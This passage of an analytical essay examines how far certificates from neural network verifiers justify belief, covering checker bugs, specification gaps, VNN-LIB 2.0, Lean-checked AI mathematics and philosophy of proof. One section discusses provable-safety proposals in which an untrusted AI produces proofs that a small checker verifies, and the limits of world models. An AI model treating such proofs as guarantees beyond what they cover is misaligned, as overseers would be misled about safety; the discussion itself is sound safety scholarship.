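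When Philipp planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false proof, while the ordinary tools that enforce the project's rules missed several defects. But the two checkers are less independent than they look. Nearly all the AI agents used the same model, and those that wrote the Rust checkers had read the Isabelle definitions, so an error in a definition could end up in both.

Pollack relies on experience to justify trusting compilers and processors. Their many users test them in daily work, and it's easy to repeat a check with a different compiler on a different machine. He considers it "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake, and worries more about bugs in the checker. He concedes that belief in a machine-checked proof then depends on knowledge of the physical world, which he thinks an ordinary mathematical proof doesn't require.

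The regress is usually harmless because each new layer is less likely to fail than the one it checks, or fails for different reasons. A bug in a checker leads to a false belief only if the verifier is also wrong and the bug lets that error through. Suppose a verifier wrongly reports "holds" once in 500 times, and its checker misses one in 100 of those errors. A user would then accept a false claim once in 50,000 times. This calculation fails if the verifier and the checker share a faulty component, or if someone writes a certificate to exploit a known bug like the one in drat-trim.

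By this standard, a processor at the end of the chain and a small kernel with thousands of users are minor concerns. Gurobi is a bigger one, because it is large and several verifiers also use it. But the weakest part is probably the program that translates a network into equations. It has few users, the soundness theorem for Marabou's checker doesn't cover it, and an error there can pass every later check. It is easy to test, though, by running some inputs the certificate covers through the real network and substituting the values of its neurons into the certificate's equations, which should hold apart from rounding. The mistranslated toy network fails this test, since x = −1 gives an output of 2 where the equations require 1. The test can't detect a mistake in the output condition, so a person still has to read that part.

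## Does the proved statement say what people want to know?

The statement a verifier proves is usually narrower than what people want to know, and no proof can show that the two match. Someone buying a camera system for a car wants it to recognise pedestrians, but a verifier can prove only that no list of numbers in a specified set leads to certain outputs. Even if the checker is sound and the network computes without rounding, someone still has to judge whether that property is a good enough substitute for recognising pedestrians.

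### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the word "program" covers both an abstract text and the thing that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. You can prove theorems about the text, but you can't prove that a machine will behave as the text requires, because a memory chip can fail and a processor can differ from its manual. Knowledge of a machine comes from observation, so it is never as certain as a theorem. Fetzer concluded that verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

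Many formal-methods researchers were furious. Ten of them replied in the same journal in 1989, complaining mainly that Fetzer had misrepresented the field. They saw proof as a way to find errors and raise confidence, and didn't claim that it gave certainty about physical machines. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about a microprocessor called Viper, was closer to Fetzer's view. She wrote in 1989 that logic can't be applied to the physical chip, which people can only observe and measure, or to the designers' intention. Somebody has to write that intention down, and no proof can confirm that they did so accurately.

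Fetzer's argument still holds after these replies, but it weakens the case for verification less than he thought. A proof that y stays below 1.5 on the toy network replaces infinitely many tests with a few assumptions, such as that the processor adds correctly. Nobody can prove that assumption, but people have very good evidence for it. Cohn's point about intentions is more serious for neural networks, because the evidence that a specification captures what people want is often much weaker.

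Kallel and El Louadi (2026) turn Fetzer's argument into a regress in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. Suppose you want a machine to prove that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. A proof can relate only formal statements, so you first have to write Q formally, as S′. But then you need to know whether S′ means the same as Q, which is the problem you started with. At some point, a person has to judge that a formal statement means the same as Q.

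Their conclusion that machines can't check this match even in principle doesn't follow. The regress rules out a proof, but a language model can still read Q and S and give an opinion, as a person does. How much to trust either opinion depends on how often it is right. A machine can also help the person, for instance by deriving surprising consequences of a specification. If it shows that an aircraft specification allows a turn towards the intruder, an engineer will notice the mistake more easily than by reading the faulty line.

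### A small region around one image

Local robustness, the standard specification, requires a network's label to stay the same near one image but not to be correct, so it poorly captures whether the network recognises the object. A network that labels every image a 7 is locally robust around every image at every distance. In practice, people usually verify robustness around images that the network already labels correctly. A person has supplied the correct label for each of these images, and the proof shows that the network gives nearby images the same label.

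The region contains few of the variations people care about. With ε = 0.05, each pixel can change by at most a twentieth of the full brightness range. Moving the 7 one pixel to the right would change some pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to nearly white, so the shifted 7 falls outside the region. A 7 in somebody else's handwriting also falls outside it.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover the inputs the network will meet in operation (the data manifold), but that in most cases nobody can define this set mathematically. Researchers usually specify small regions around the images in a data set instead. A network can be robust in every one of these regions and still mislabel a new image that falls outside them.

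Proofs about many test images support a statistical conclusion about new ones. In Murray's experiments, for example, 95.74% of the MNIST test images passed the exact-arithmetic check. Roughly the same share of new digits should pass if they come from the same source as the test digits. This estimate is useful, but no certificate covers the assumption that the source is the same. The assumption could be false if the new digits were scanned on a different machine or came from a country where people write 7 differently.

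The choice of ε matters as much as the choice of images. For nearly every network, each test image has some distance within which the label doesn't change. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously, so a small enough change to the image can't remove a label's strict lead. A robustness claim therefore has practical content only if somebody fixes ε in advance and can explain why changes of that size matter.

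Some specifications come closer to what people care about. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for its networks. One of them forbids the network to advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Proving this property doesn't prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on the later advice, the pilot's response and how both aircraft move.

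### Violations that people would dispute

A specification can also be too strict. If a small change turns an ambiguous 0 into something that looks like a 6, a network that answers 6 violates local robustness, even though its answer isn't an obvious mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, tried to measure how often this happens.

They imagined an expert, or "oracle", who gives each image a set of acceptable labels. An ambiguous digit might get both 0 and 6. If the network's label for a counterexample is in the expert's set for that image, the counterexample is disputable, and they call it a false positive. Otherwise the network has made a genuine mistake.

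Researchers ran α,β-CROWN on three digit networks and three photograph networks from VNN-COMP, using 1,000 randomly chosen images from each data set. Asking people about thousands of counterexamples would have taken too long, so they used other networks in place of the expert. They counted a label as acceptable if at least three of nine networks chose it for digits, or at least four of thirteen for photographs. By this standard, 5.7% of the counterexamples for digits (190 of 3,320) and 3.4% of those for photographs (75 of 2,231) were disputable.

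The researchers then looked at the counterexamples themselves for one digit network and one photograph network, both at ε = 0.03:

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| Disputable according to the substitute networks | 48 | 12 |
| Disputable according to the researchers | 79 | 35 |
| Disputable according to both | 35 | 8 |

The researchers judged 11.4% of the digit counterexamples and 5.7% of the photograph ones disputable. (The paper reports 12.86% for digits, but its own counts give 11.4%.) The substitute networks missed 44 of the 79 disputable digits and 27 of the 35 disputable photographs, so they are a bad replacement for a person. However, the researchers judged the images themselves, and other people might disagree about which ones are disputable.

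Afzal and colleagues also tried a more tolerant specification that allows any label the substitute networks accept for the original image. If those networks accept both 4 and 9, a counterexample must be a neighbour that the network under test labels as something else. On the same digit network, disputable counterexamples fell from 79 to 22.

The results for this network only weakly support their conclusion that standard robustness is too conservative and prevents verifiers from approving networks an expert would trust. The tolerant specification raised the number of verified images from 294 to 307, out of 993. Most of the improvement was in the counterexamples, where the number of genuine ones rose from 616 to 660. So at least 44 of the 79 images with a disputable counterexample also had a genuine mistake nearby, which means that most of those images were correctly rejected under the standard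 specification, even though the counterexamples found were disputable.

The tolerant specification also has a drawback, because its meaning depends on the labels of nine other networks, which nobody has verified. If three of them wrongly give 7 as a possible label for a 1, the verifier will not flag that mistake in the network it is checking, and a "holds" result will guarantee less than the user thinks.

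### From feet to input vectors

Even a good specification has to survive translation into the numbers that the network receives. People describe a situation in feet, speeds or photographs, while the network takes a vector, usually after some rescaling. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference the embedding gap. They write the complete calculation as

answer = u(f(e(situation)))

where e turns the situation into an input vector, f is the network, and u turns the output vector into an answer. A guarantee about the whole program needs three proofs. One shows that f has the stated property. Another shows that any network with this property gives answers with the right property in problem terms, once e and u are included. The last shows that such answers make the rest of the program behave correctly. A neural network verifier supplies only the proof about f.

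Suppose a collision avoidance network takes the input x = (d − 20,000)/60,000, where d is a distance in feet. A specification for all distances of at least 56,000 feet then uses the condition x ≥ 0.6. If an engineer later changes the divisor to 70,000 and retrains the network, x ≥ 0.6 will cover only distances of at least 62,000 feet. The old specification file will still work and the verifier may still return "holds", but the proof will no longer cover distances from 56,000 to 62,000 feet.

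The same can happen with ε. Many image systems divide each pixel's brightness by a constant before the network sees it. If the constant is 0.25, a change of 0.03 in brightness becomes a change of 0.12 in the network's input. Someone who writes 0.03 into the specification without converting it proves robustness only to brightness changes of up to 0.0075, a quarter of what they intended.

Some inputs don't correspond naturally to real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 or 1. The exact specification allows only those two values, but each such input doubles the number of combinations the verifier has to cover, so ten inputs give 1,024. The usual shortcut is to allow every number from 0 to 1. If the verifier proves the property for that whole range, the proof also covers 0 and 1. But the verifier may instead report a violation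 at 0.97, which is neither "no" nor "yes", and the user then doesn't know whether the property holds for the inputs that can occur.

A developer can easily fix part of this by adding the rescaling to the network as a first layer, since it is an affine operation, and writing the specification in feet. The verifier then checks the rescaling along with the rest of the network. A more general solution is a specification language in which the user also defines e and u. Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one attempt to support this, a language called Vehicle, which translates specifications written in the problem's terms into queries for a verifier. Vehicle also lets users continue the proof about the rest of the program in Agda, a proof system.

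### What VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes

Most verifiers read specifications in a format called VNN-LIB, but until recently nobody had defined precisely what a VNN-LIB file meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of the first version. It had no formal grammar, so developers built tools that accepted incompatible variants. It had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a verifier handled files correctly. It also gave users no way to state whether they meant real numbers or floating-point numbers.

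Matthew Daggitt announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (December 2025). He says it has a formal grammar and semantics, and that a specification can now refer to several networks, to a network with several inputs, and to hidden layers. His team also wrote the definitions in Agda, which checks that they are consistent with one another, and released parsers for tool developers.

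Support for several networks matters because it lets a verifier check the files that will actually run. Before the new version, a user who wanted to prove that a compressed network agrees with the original had to merge the two into a single file, so the verifier checked a combined network that nobody would deploy.

The new semantics is still incomplete, because the network itself comes in a separate file, usually in a format called ONNX, which has no formal semantics. In 2024, the ONNX documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. A working group has been preparing a precise definition of part of ONNX since 2024, but had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote their paper. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format has to supply, such as its number types and the function that each network file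 computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. This is a sensible design, because VNN-LIB won't need a new version whenever ONNX changes. But a specification for an ONNX network won't have a complete formal meaning until somebody defines ONNX formally.

A VNN-LIB 2.0 specification declares the shape of a network's inputs and outputs but doesn't name the network file, which the user chooses when running the verifier. Roy and colleagues designed it this way so that people can re-export a network without rewriting the specification. But an older version of a network will usually fit the same declaration as the current one, so a certificate should identify the exact network file as well as the specification.

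A specification can be valid VNN-LIB and still mean the wrong thing. Verifiers search for violations, so the user has to write down the negation of the property. "7 scores higher than every other digit" becomes "0 scores at least as high as 7, or 1 does, or 2 does", and so on for all nine other digits. If the user writes "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches for an image on which all nine score at least as high as 7 at once. Such images are much rarer, so the verifier will probably return "holds" even if the network often mistakes a 7 for a 1. The input variables still stand for whatever numbers the network receives, so the user remains responsible for the conversion from feet unless it is part of the network file.

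### Ten checked theorems

Mathematicians recently had a similar problem on a larger scale. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results with proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the arguments, and that the model then wrote the Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the ten main files rely only on the three standard axioms and contain no "sorry", which marks a missing proof in Lean. These checks do not answer Pollack's second question, whether each Lean statement is the conjecture named in the title.

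Kallel and El Louadi measured how much reading it would take to answer this. The proofs are 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so a reader who trusts Lean can skip more than 99.7% of the material. But the statements contain 218 definitions written specially for the release, some of which replace standard ones from Lean's mathematical library, and a reader has to compare each definition with its usual meaning. The repository's records list the review as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, although they concede that somebody may have done so without recording it.

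One result did cause a dispute. It concerns Alain Connes's conjecture that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. The conjecture covers only groups in which every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups fail this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the critique, other commentators found an apparent error in it, and people questioned who had written it. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the dispute was unresolved at the end of August, and no specialist had publicly explained what the 223-line statement meant.

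The Lean proof settles more of this dispute than they acknowledge. By their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean doesn't let a proof apply a lemma to groups that don't meet the lemma's assumptions. So unless Lean has a bug, the groups in the formal theorem satisfy the condition. The critique could then be right only about the written manuscript, and only if the manuscript's groups differ from those in the Lean proof.

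We still need to check whether the other definitions are right. Kallel and El Louadi point to one definition that tests a property of a group only on spaces from a restricted collection. This restriction seems harmless for the countable groups in the conjecture, because they need to be tested only on spaces with a countable basis, and the collection includes a copy of every such space. But it takes a specialist to see that, and the release has 217 other definitions to check.

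Later sources support OpenAI's result, though none is an audit of the Lean statement. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a separate counterexample to the same conjecture and describes OpenAI's groups as meeting the condition. If Zhou's proof is correct, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's version is wrong. The online encyclopedia MathWorld also presents OpenAI's result as established.

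Careful people also make mistakes when stating theorems. Kallel and El Louadi cite one from the project to verify the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. The project's blueprint bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended theorem needs one constant c for all packings, but the argument allowed c to depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and checking the proof wouldn't show which one the author meant.

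Network specifications are usually far easier to read than the definitions behind the Connes result, but it is harder to decide whether a specification is right. Specialists can in principle agree on exactly what Connes conjectured, whereas nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian for the formal statement to match. A reader can only judge whether the statement is close enough for a particular use.

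### Proofs of safety for advanced AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using formal proof for much more ambitious claims. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argued that people should run very capable AI systems only if those systems provably meet human requirements. They expected an untrusted AI to find the proofs, so that people would have to trust only a small proof checker. They also hoped that AI could extract the algorithms a network had learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

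David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Local robustness has no world model because it doesn't cover what happens after the network gives its answer.

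Critics replied with a version of Fetzer's argument. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a model of the world and that nobody has a model good enough for the threats people worry about. To prove that an AI won't help create a dangerous virus, for example, you would need to predict what a DNA sequence does in a human body. Writing the specification would be no easier, because it would have to define harm.

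The framework doesn't require a perfect world model. It allows for models that are uncertain or deliberately cautious and for proofs that bound the probability of harm without excluding it. A specification can also cover a few particular harms and leave the rest to other safeguards. This answers the objection that the framework needs an exact simulation of reality, but it leaves the quality of the model as the main source of doubt. Suppose that the proof limits the probability of harm to δ if the world model is adequate, and that the probability of its being inadequate is q. Then

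P(harm) ≤ δ + q

If δ is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the guarantee is only about 1%. Making δ a thousand times smaller would hardly change that. The only way to improve the guarantee much is to reduce q, which takes experiments, expert review and monitoring of the system in use.

In the OpenAI results of August 2026, an AI system wrote long proofs that a small kernel could check, which is part of what Tegmark and Omohundro expected. The results give little reason to expect the same progress on specifications. Kallel and El Louadi recommend making the review of formal statements a named job, with time set aside for it. In mathematics, the reviewer must know both Lean and the relevant field. Reviewers of a safety specification covering biology or power grids would also have to judge which dangers the world model has left out.

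## Is an unchecked certificate as good as an informal proof?

An unchecked certificate usually justifies less belief than an informal proof that competent mathematicians have read. Mathematicians accept most theorems because of informal proofs that skip many steps and that no machine has checked, whereas a certificate's steps are written out. But people who follow a good proof usually see why the theorem should be true, and this often lets them repair a faulty step. Hardly anyone can see why a trained network's weights should give it a particular property. Until somebody runs a checker, the main reason to believe a certificate is the track record of the verifier that produced it.

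Some certificates go unchecked in practice. For example, the checker ran out of time or memory on some of the certificates NeuralSAT produced. A customer could also receive a certificate in a format that none of their tools can read.

### The derivation behind a proof

Philosophers disagree about why an informal proof justifies belief in a theorem. The Standard View, as Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) call it in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, is that an informal proof does so because somebody could turn it into a formal derivation. A derivation is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Mathematicians rarely write one. The Bourbaki group of mathematicians, quoted in Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2019), wrote that they normally stop once translation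 into a formal language would be "no more than an exercise of patience".

Jody Azzouni gave a well-known version of this view in 2004, arguing that an ordinary proof indicates a derivation that a machine could check, and that this explains why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs work. In a later chapter, *Does Reason Evolve?*, he compares the idea to grammar. People mostly speak in broken phrases, but someone with the right training could turn these into complete sentences. *Interpreting Naproche* (2014) offers some practical support for his view. It describes a program that automatically turns simple proofs in natural language into derivations, though research papers leave far more for the reader to fill in than simple proofs do.

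If a derivation that nobody has written can justify belief, one that is already in a file should presumably do so even better. But the link between the proof and the derivation matters. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) points out that defenders of the Standard View, such as Jeremy Avigad and Saunders Mac Lane, expect people to be able to produce the derivation from the proof in question. They need this condition because, if it were enough for some derivation of the theorem to exist, a hopeless argument for a provable theorem would count as a good proof.

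Suppose we split on every ReLU of a network in exact arithmetic, with a specification made of linear conditions. By Farkas' lemma, every leaf without a violation has a list of multipliers that proves it has none. A valid certificate therefore exists exactly when the property holds, so saying that one exists is just another way of saying that the verdict is true. To justify believing the verdict, we need a reason to think that the verifier found such a certificate, or that the file it wrote is one.

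### Objections to the missing derivation

Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, finds a regress in the idea that a proof is a recipe for a derivation. To be convinced by the recipe, a reader has to believe that it will produce a suitable derivation. That is also a mathematical claim that needs justification, and another recipe would raise the same question. Similarly, a user who is told that running a verifier for an hour would produce a derivation needs a reason to believe it, such as a proof that the verifier is sound. A certificate file avoids part of the problem because the user can inspect the steps, but the user still needs a reason to think they are correct.

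Fenner Tanswell's *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs* raises a different objection, arguing that each informal proof corresponds to so many formal ones that it's unclear which of them is supposed to explain its correctness. According to Weatherall and Wolfson, Avigad doesn't see this as a problem. He thinks it helps explain how an informal proof can reliably convince people that at least one formal proof exists. This seems a good reply if the question is only whether to believe the theorem. The existence of many proofs also gives certificates an advantage over bare verdicts. The claim about the toy network, for example, has one proof with two leaves and another without any splits. A certificate commits the verifier to one proof that someone can check, whereas a bare "holds" is compatible with either.

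Yehuda Rav thought the Standard View leaves out the most important part of a proof. In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), he distinguished a proof, which has "an irreducible semantic content", from a derivation, which consists of symbols in a formal system. People follow a proof because they know what its terms mean. If they can't see how B follows from A, they fill in intermediate claims until they can, with no fixed limit on the number. In a later paper, Rav doubted that machine checking would add confidence, because people would suspect a mistake in the transcription or the program if a machine rejected a derivation, and would learn only that someone had transcribed and checked it correctly if the machine accepted it.

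Azzouni replies in his chapter that formal languages have meanings too. The formulas of arithmetic are normally about numbers, and the rules of inference correspond to implications between meaningful statements. In *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, Pelc (2014) responds more directly to Rav's doubt about checking. A successful check may not show that the informal proof was correct, but it gives us a reason to believe the theorem, because the theorem is the last line of the derivation. This reply works particularly well for certificates, since there is usually no informal proof to mistranslate, although the translation of the network into equations still has to be right.

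Although Pelc defends machine checking against Rav, he rejects Azzouni's view because derivations may be too long. He imagines that every published theorem has a derivation of at most 1,000 steps, counting each earlier theorem as one step, an assumption he calls "blatantly false". Authors would submit these derivations with their papers, a public program would check them, and a central archive would keep the results. Pelc thinks this system would give us more confidence in theorems, especially obscure ones whose proofs we have no time to read.

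His argument then turns on the length of real derivations. Let P be the number of elementary particles in the observable universe, τ an upper bound on the time left before the universe can no longer process information, and t the shortest time in which anything observable can happen, about 10^−43 seconds. Even a computer made of the whole universe could then check at most

M = P × τ / t

steps. If the shortest derivation of a theorem is longer than M, nobody could ever check it, so it can't give anyone a reason to believe the theorem. Pelc doesn't claim that Fermat's last theorem is such a case. He claims that nobody had justified any upper bound on the length of its shortest derivation, and that people who gain confidence from a derivation have to show that it could in principle be checked.

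This sets a very high burden of proof. A defender of Azzouni can reply that people have formalised difficult theorems, including the four-colour theorem, and that this gives some reason to expect that others can be formalised too. Modern libraries for proof systems like Lean also resemble Pelc's imaginary archive, because a new proof can cite theorems that the system has already checked. Pelc's argument no longer applies to a theorem once someone has formalised it.

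A certificate's length is known from the start. Splitting on all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network would give 2^300 leaves, about 2 × 10^90. Pelc doesn't calculate M, but 10^80 particles working for 10^100 years would put it at around 10^230. The full tree is below that limit, though no real computer could process it. For the digit classifier with 1,750 ReLUs, the full tree has about 10^527 leaves, which is above it. Yet the certificates that Marabou wrote for these networks were short enough to check. Pelc's objection is therefore a good reason to prefer a certificate to a derivation that nobody has written.

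Azzouni no longer thinks that formal derivations explain why mathematicians agree. In the notes to *Does Reason Evolve?*, he says he realised in 2005 that mathematicians probably don't have the kind of access to derivations that would explain how they judge proofs. Derivations could still serve as a standard that a correct proof has to meet, but having a standard is no reason to think that a particular proof meets it.

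### Good arguments with mistakes in them

In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), Silvia De Toffoli uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that competent people have checked and accept as a proof, whether or not it is one. She argues that a simil-proof can justify belief even if someone later finds an error. Her account doesn't rely on a hidden derivation.

One example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a serious mistake in 1890. On De Toffoli's account, a mathematician who had carefully studied Kempe's argument in 1885 could have been justified in believing the theorem. That seems right, since we wouldn't call such a person careless.

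One worry is that this account makes justification depend on a community's standards, which may be poor. De Toffoli can answer that justification isn't supposed to require truth, and that her account doesn't require everyone's standards to be equally good. But her account doesn't help an unchecked certificate much, because nobody has judged its steps correct. The two-leaf certificate for the toy network can qualify once a few people have read it, but people won't read a certificate with 13,000 leaves, so it can't qualify in the same way.

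Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that a proof can be valuable without being formally correct, and vice versa. By "valuable" they mostly mean that it helps mathematicians understand something. This matters less for verification, where users mainly want to know whether the property is true and would be happy with a proof that taught them nothing else. But Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that our confidence in a written proof comes from the work of creating, refining and checking it. Without that work, they think, the marks on the page would be no evidence of its correctness. This is too strong for a certificate from a verifier with a good record, since that record is some evidence, but it is right for a certificate of unknown origin. A program could fill a file with thousands of leaves and random multipliers, and a person scrolling through it would probably not notice anything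 wrong.

### Results that nobody has followed

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked far more cases than a person could work through. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read and check the whole argument. Nobody could check the computer's part this way, so people had to trust that the machine had worked as intended. Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem rests partly on something like an experiment.

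Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord replied in *Computers, Justification, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2007). They distinguish searching for a proof from checking it. The search can use any amount of complicated software if it leaves a proof that a small, fixed program can check. They could point to a 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, which a proof system had checked from start to finish. Users of that proof don't have to trust programs written specially for the theorem. They argue that its justification isn't fundamentally different from that of a surveyable proof.

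This is a good reply to Tymoczko and the best general argument for certificates, but it works only for proofs that a checker has accepted. Users of an unchecked certificate still have to trust the software that did the search, as people did in 1976.

Tyler Burge offered another defense of computer proofs in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argued that a person can accept a computer's result and still have a priori warrant, meaning warrant that doesn't depend on sense experience. We need our eyes to read a proof on paper, but we don't normally count eyesight as part of the reason the theorem is true. Burge thought the same could apply to reading a result on a screen. He held that people are entitled to accept what a source presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it.

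Users of neural network verifiers often have reasons for doubt. They know that verifiers have rounding errors and that at least one popular tool ignored eight of nine wrong labels. Burge's entitlement therefore isn't enough for an informed user, who needs some evidence that these errors haven't affected the result. Running a checker on the certificate would remove much of the doubt. Whether the user's warrant is then a priori makes little difference to someone deciding whether to install the network.

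Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey apply Burge's argument to AI in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They agree with him about Appel and Haken's program, because it automated a kind of reasoning that people already do. A large neural network is different, because people can't follow how it reaches its answers. They argue that we can still get a priori knowledge from such a system if we attach a proof checker that automates the way people check proofs, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

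Most verifiers are ordinary programs whose methods people understand, even if the network they analyse is opaque. Duede and Davey's worry therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary verifier's certificate. It would apply to a certificate written by a language model, but if a sound checker accepted the certificate, its origin wouldn't matter. An unchecked certificate from a language model would be much worse evidence than one from an ordinary verifier, unless the model had a good record on this kind of task.

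### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that formal proofs about programs would never earn the trust that people give to theorems. Mathematicians read a theorem's proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, which gives them many chances to find a mistake. They said nobody does this with proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and boring.

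Pelc supports their account of mathematics with an imaginary bet. You win $10,000 unless someone convincingly refutes a given theorem within a year, in which case you lose $10,000. Pelc would bet on the Riemann mapping theorem, a famous result in complex analysis, though he has never seen its proof, because many people have proved it in different ways and used it. He would refuse to bet on a new result of his own, on a recent thesis in a respected journal, or on a minor theorem with a complicated proof from an obscure conference in 1970.

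These refusals show that he wants near certainty before he risks so much money, not that he thinks the theorems are probably false. If there were a 1% chance of losing, the bet would still be worth $9,800 on average. Many verifier users also want near certainty. A verdict from a tool that is wrong once in 500 times would be an excellent bet at even odds, but may not be reliable enough for an aircraft.

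Certificates closely fit the description in De Millo and colleagues' 1979 paper. Nobody teaches a certificate's lists of multipliers or uses them to prove anything else, and if the developers retrain the network, the proof no longer applies. Kallel and El Louadi think the paper's central point still holds despite the success of machine checking, because only readers can make a piece of mathematics trustworthy.

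Kallel and El Louadi support this with a case from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a short version that they had checked themselves and traced the main ideas to earlier work. The result entered the literature within weeks. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the dispute over the Connes result in August, which had a Lean proof but no such human version. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two results in very different fields. Readers also helped in May partly because the argument contained ideas they could recognise, which a list of 600 multipliers doesn't.

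The best answer to De Millo and colleagues is that people can apply the social process to the checker. Many users can read it, try to break it and run it on thousands of certificates. Fixing a bug makes every later check more reliable. This process doesn't catch every bug, as the defect in drat-trim shows, but it is much more realistic than asking people to read each certificate. Like the reply by Arkoudas and Bringsjord, this answer gives no reason to trust a certificate that nobody has run through the checker.

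### Five points of comparison

*Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) distinguishes derivations from proofs: "derivations are objects; proofs are acts." An unchecked certificate is a derivation whose steps nobody has gone through yet. The table compares it with an informal proof that experts have read and with an unexecuted derivation, meaning one that nobody has written out or run.

| | Unchecked certificate | Informal proof that experts have read | Unexecuted derivation |
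|---|---|---|---|
| Do the steps exist? | Yes, in a file | The main ones do, and readers fill the gaps | No |
| Does anyone grasp why the result should hold? | Rarely | Usually | Only if there is also an informal argument |
| Can people usually repair a local error? | Yes if the property is true, no if it is false | Often | There are no written steps to repair |
| Were the checks independent? | Nobody has made any | Partly | Nobody has made any |
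| What would it cost to complete the check? | Usually seconds to hours of computing | Often months or years of expert work, though AI is reducing this | Often unknown, and possibly more than anyone could pay |

#### Whether the steps exist

A certificate clearly does best here. Formal derivations are among the most certain things we have, and O'Donnell (1999), in *The Sources of Certainty in Computation and Formal Systems*, compares this certainty to our confidence in a car with a warranty from a reliable firm. We don't think that the car will never break down, but we expect to notice the fault and get it fixed. Similarly, we can check a derivation as often as we like and correct any error we find. This makes a certificate worth having, but any error in it will remain until somebody checks it.

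#### Whether anyone understands the result

In the toy network, a person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so y can't exceed 1. If one leaf of the certificate had a misprint, that person would know a correct leaf must exist and could write it. Nobody can do this for a trained network with thousands of weights. Changing a single weight from 1 to 2 made the toy claim false, and a reader couldn't spot a change like that in a large network.

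Users sometimes have a reason to expect a property to hold before a verifier checks it. Some of the test networks by Troxell and colleagues are robust for reasons a person can follow. More often, developers have trained a network to resist small changes and then attacked it without success. This doesn't tell anyone how to fill in a missing leaf, but it makes it more likely that a "holds" verdict is correct. Suppose a verifier proves 80% of true properties and wrongly accepts 1% of false ones. If a user initially thought the property had a 50% chance of being true, a "holds" verdict leaves about a 1.2% chance that it is false. If failed attacks had already raised the user's estimate to 95%, the remaining chance is only about 0.07%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because verifiers may miss the same violations that attacks miss.

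#### Whether errors can be repaired

According to Weatherall and Wolfson, Avigad argues that ordinary mathematical methods are robust against small errors. Published proofs often contain mistakes that a competent reader can fix without changing the result.

The certificates that Marabou's checker rejected in 2022 look similar to informal proofs at first. None of the rejected leaves contained a violation, so every error was repairable. A user who had believed every verdict without checking the certificates would have had no false beliefs about these leaves.

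But the errors could be repaired because the properties were true. When a property is true, every leaf has a correct refutation, and a solver with enough time will find it. If the property is false, at least one leaf has no refutation, so the certificate cannot be repaired. Before the check, a faulty leaf that can be repaired may look exactly like one that cannot. In the PICID tests, one certificate had a gap, and the property turned out to have a counterexample.

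Informal proofs can fail in this way too, as Kempe's did. But Heawood understood Kempe's argument well enough to save part of it, and used its method to prove that five colours are enough for any map. A robustness claim that fails for ε = 0.05 may still hold for ε = 0.03, but a reader usually can't learn that from the certificate for 0.05, so someone has to run the verifier again.

#### Whether the checks were independent

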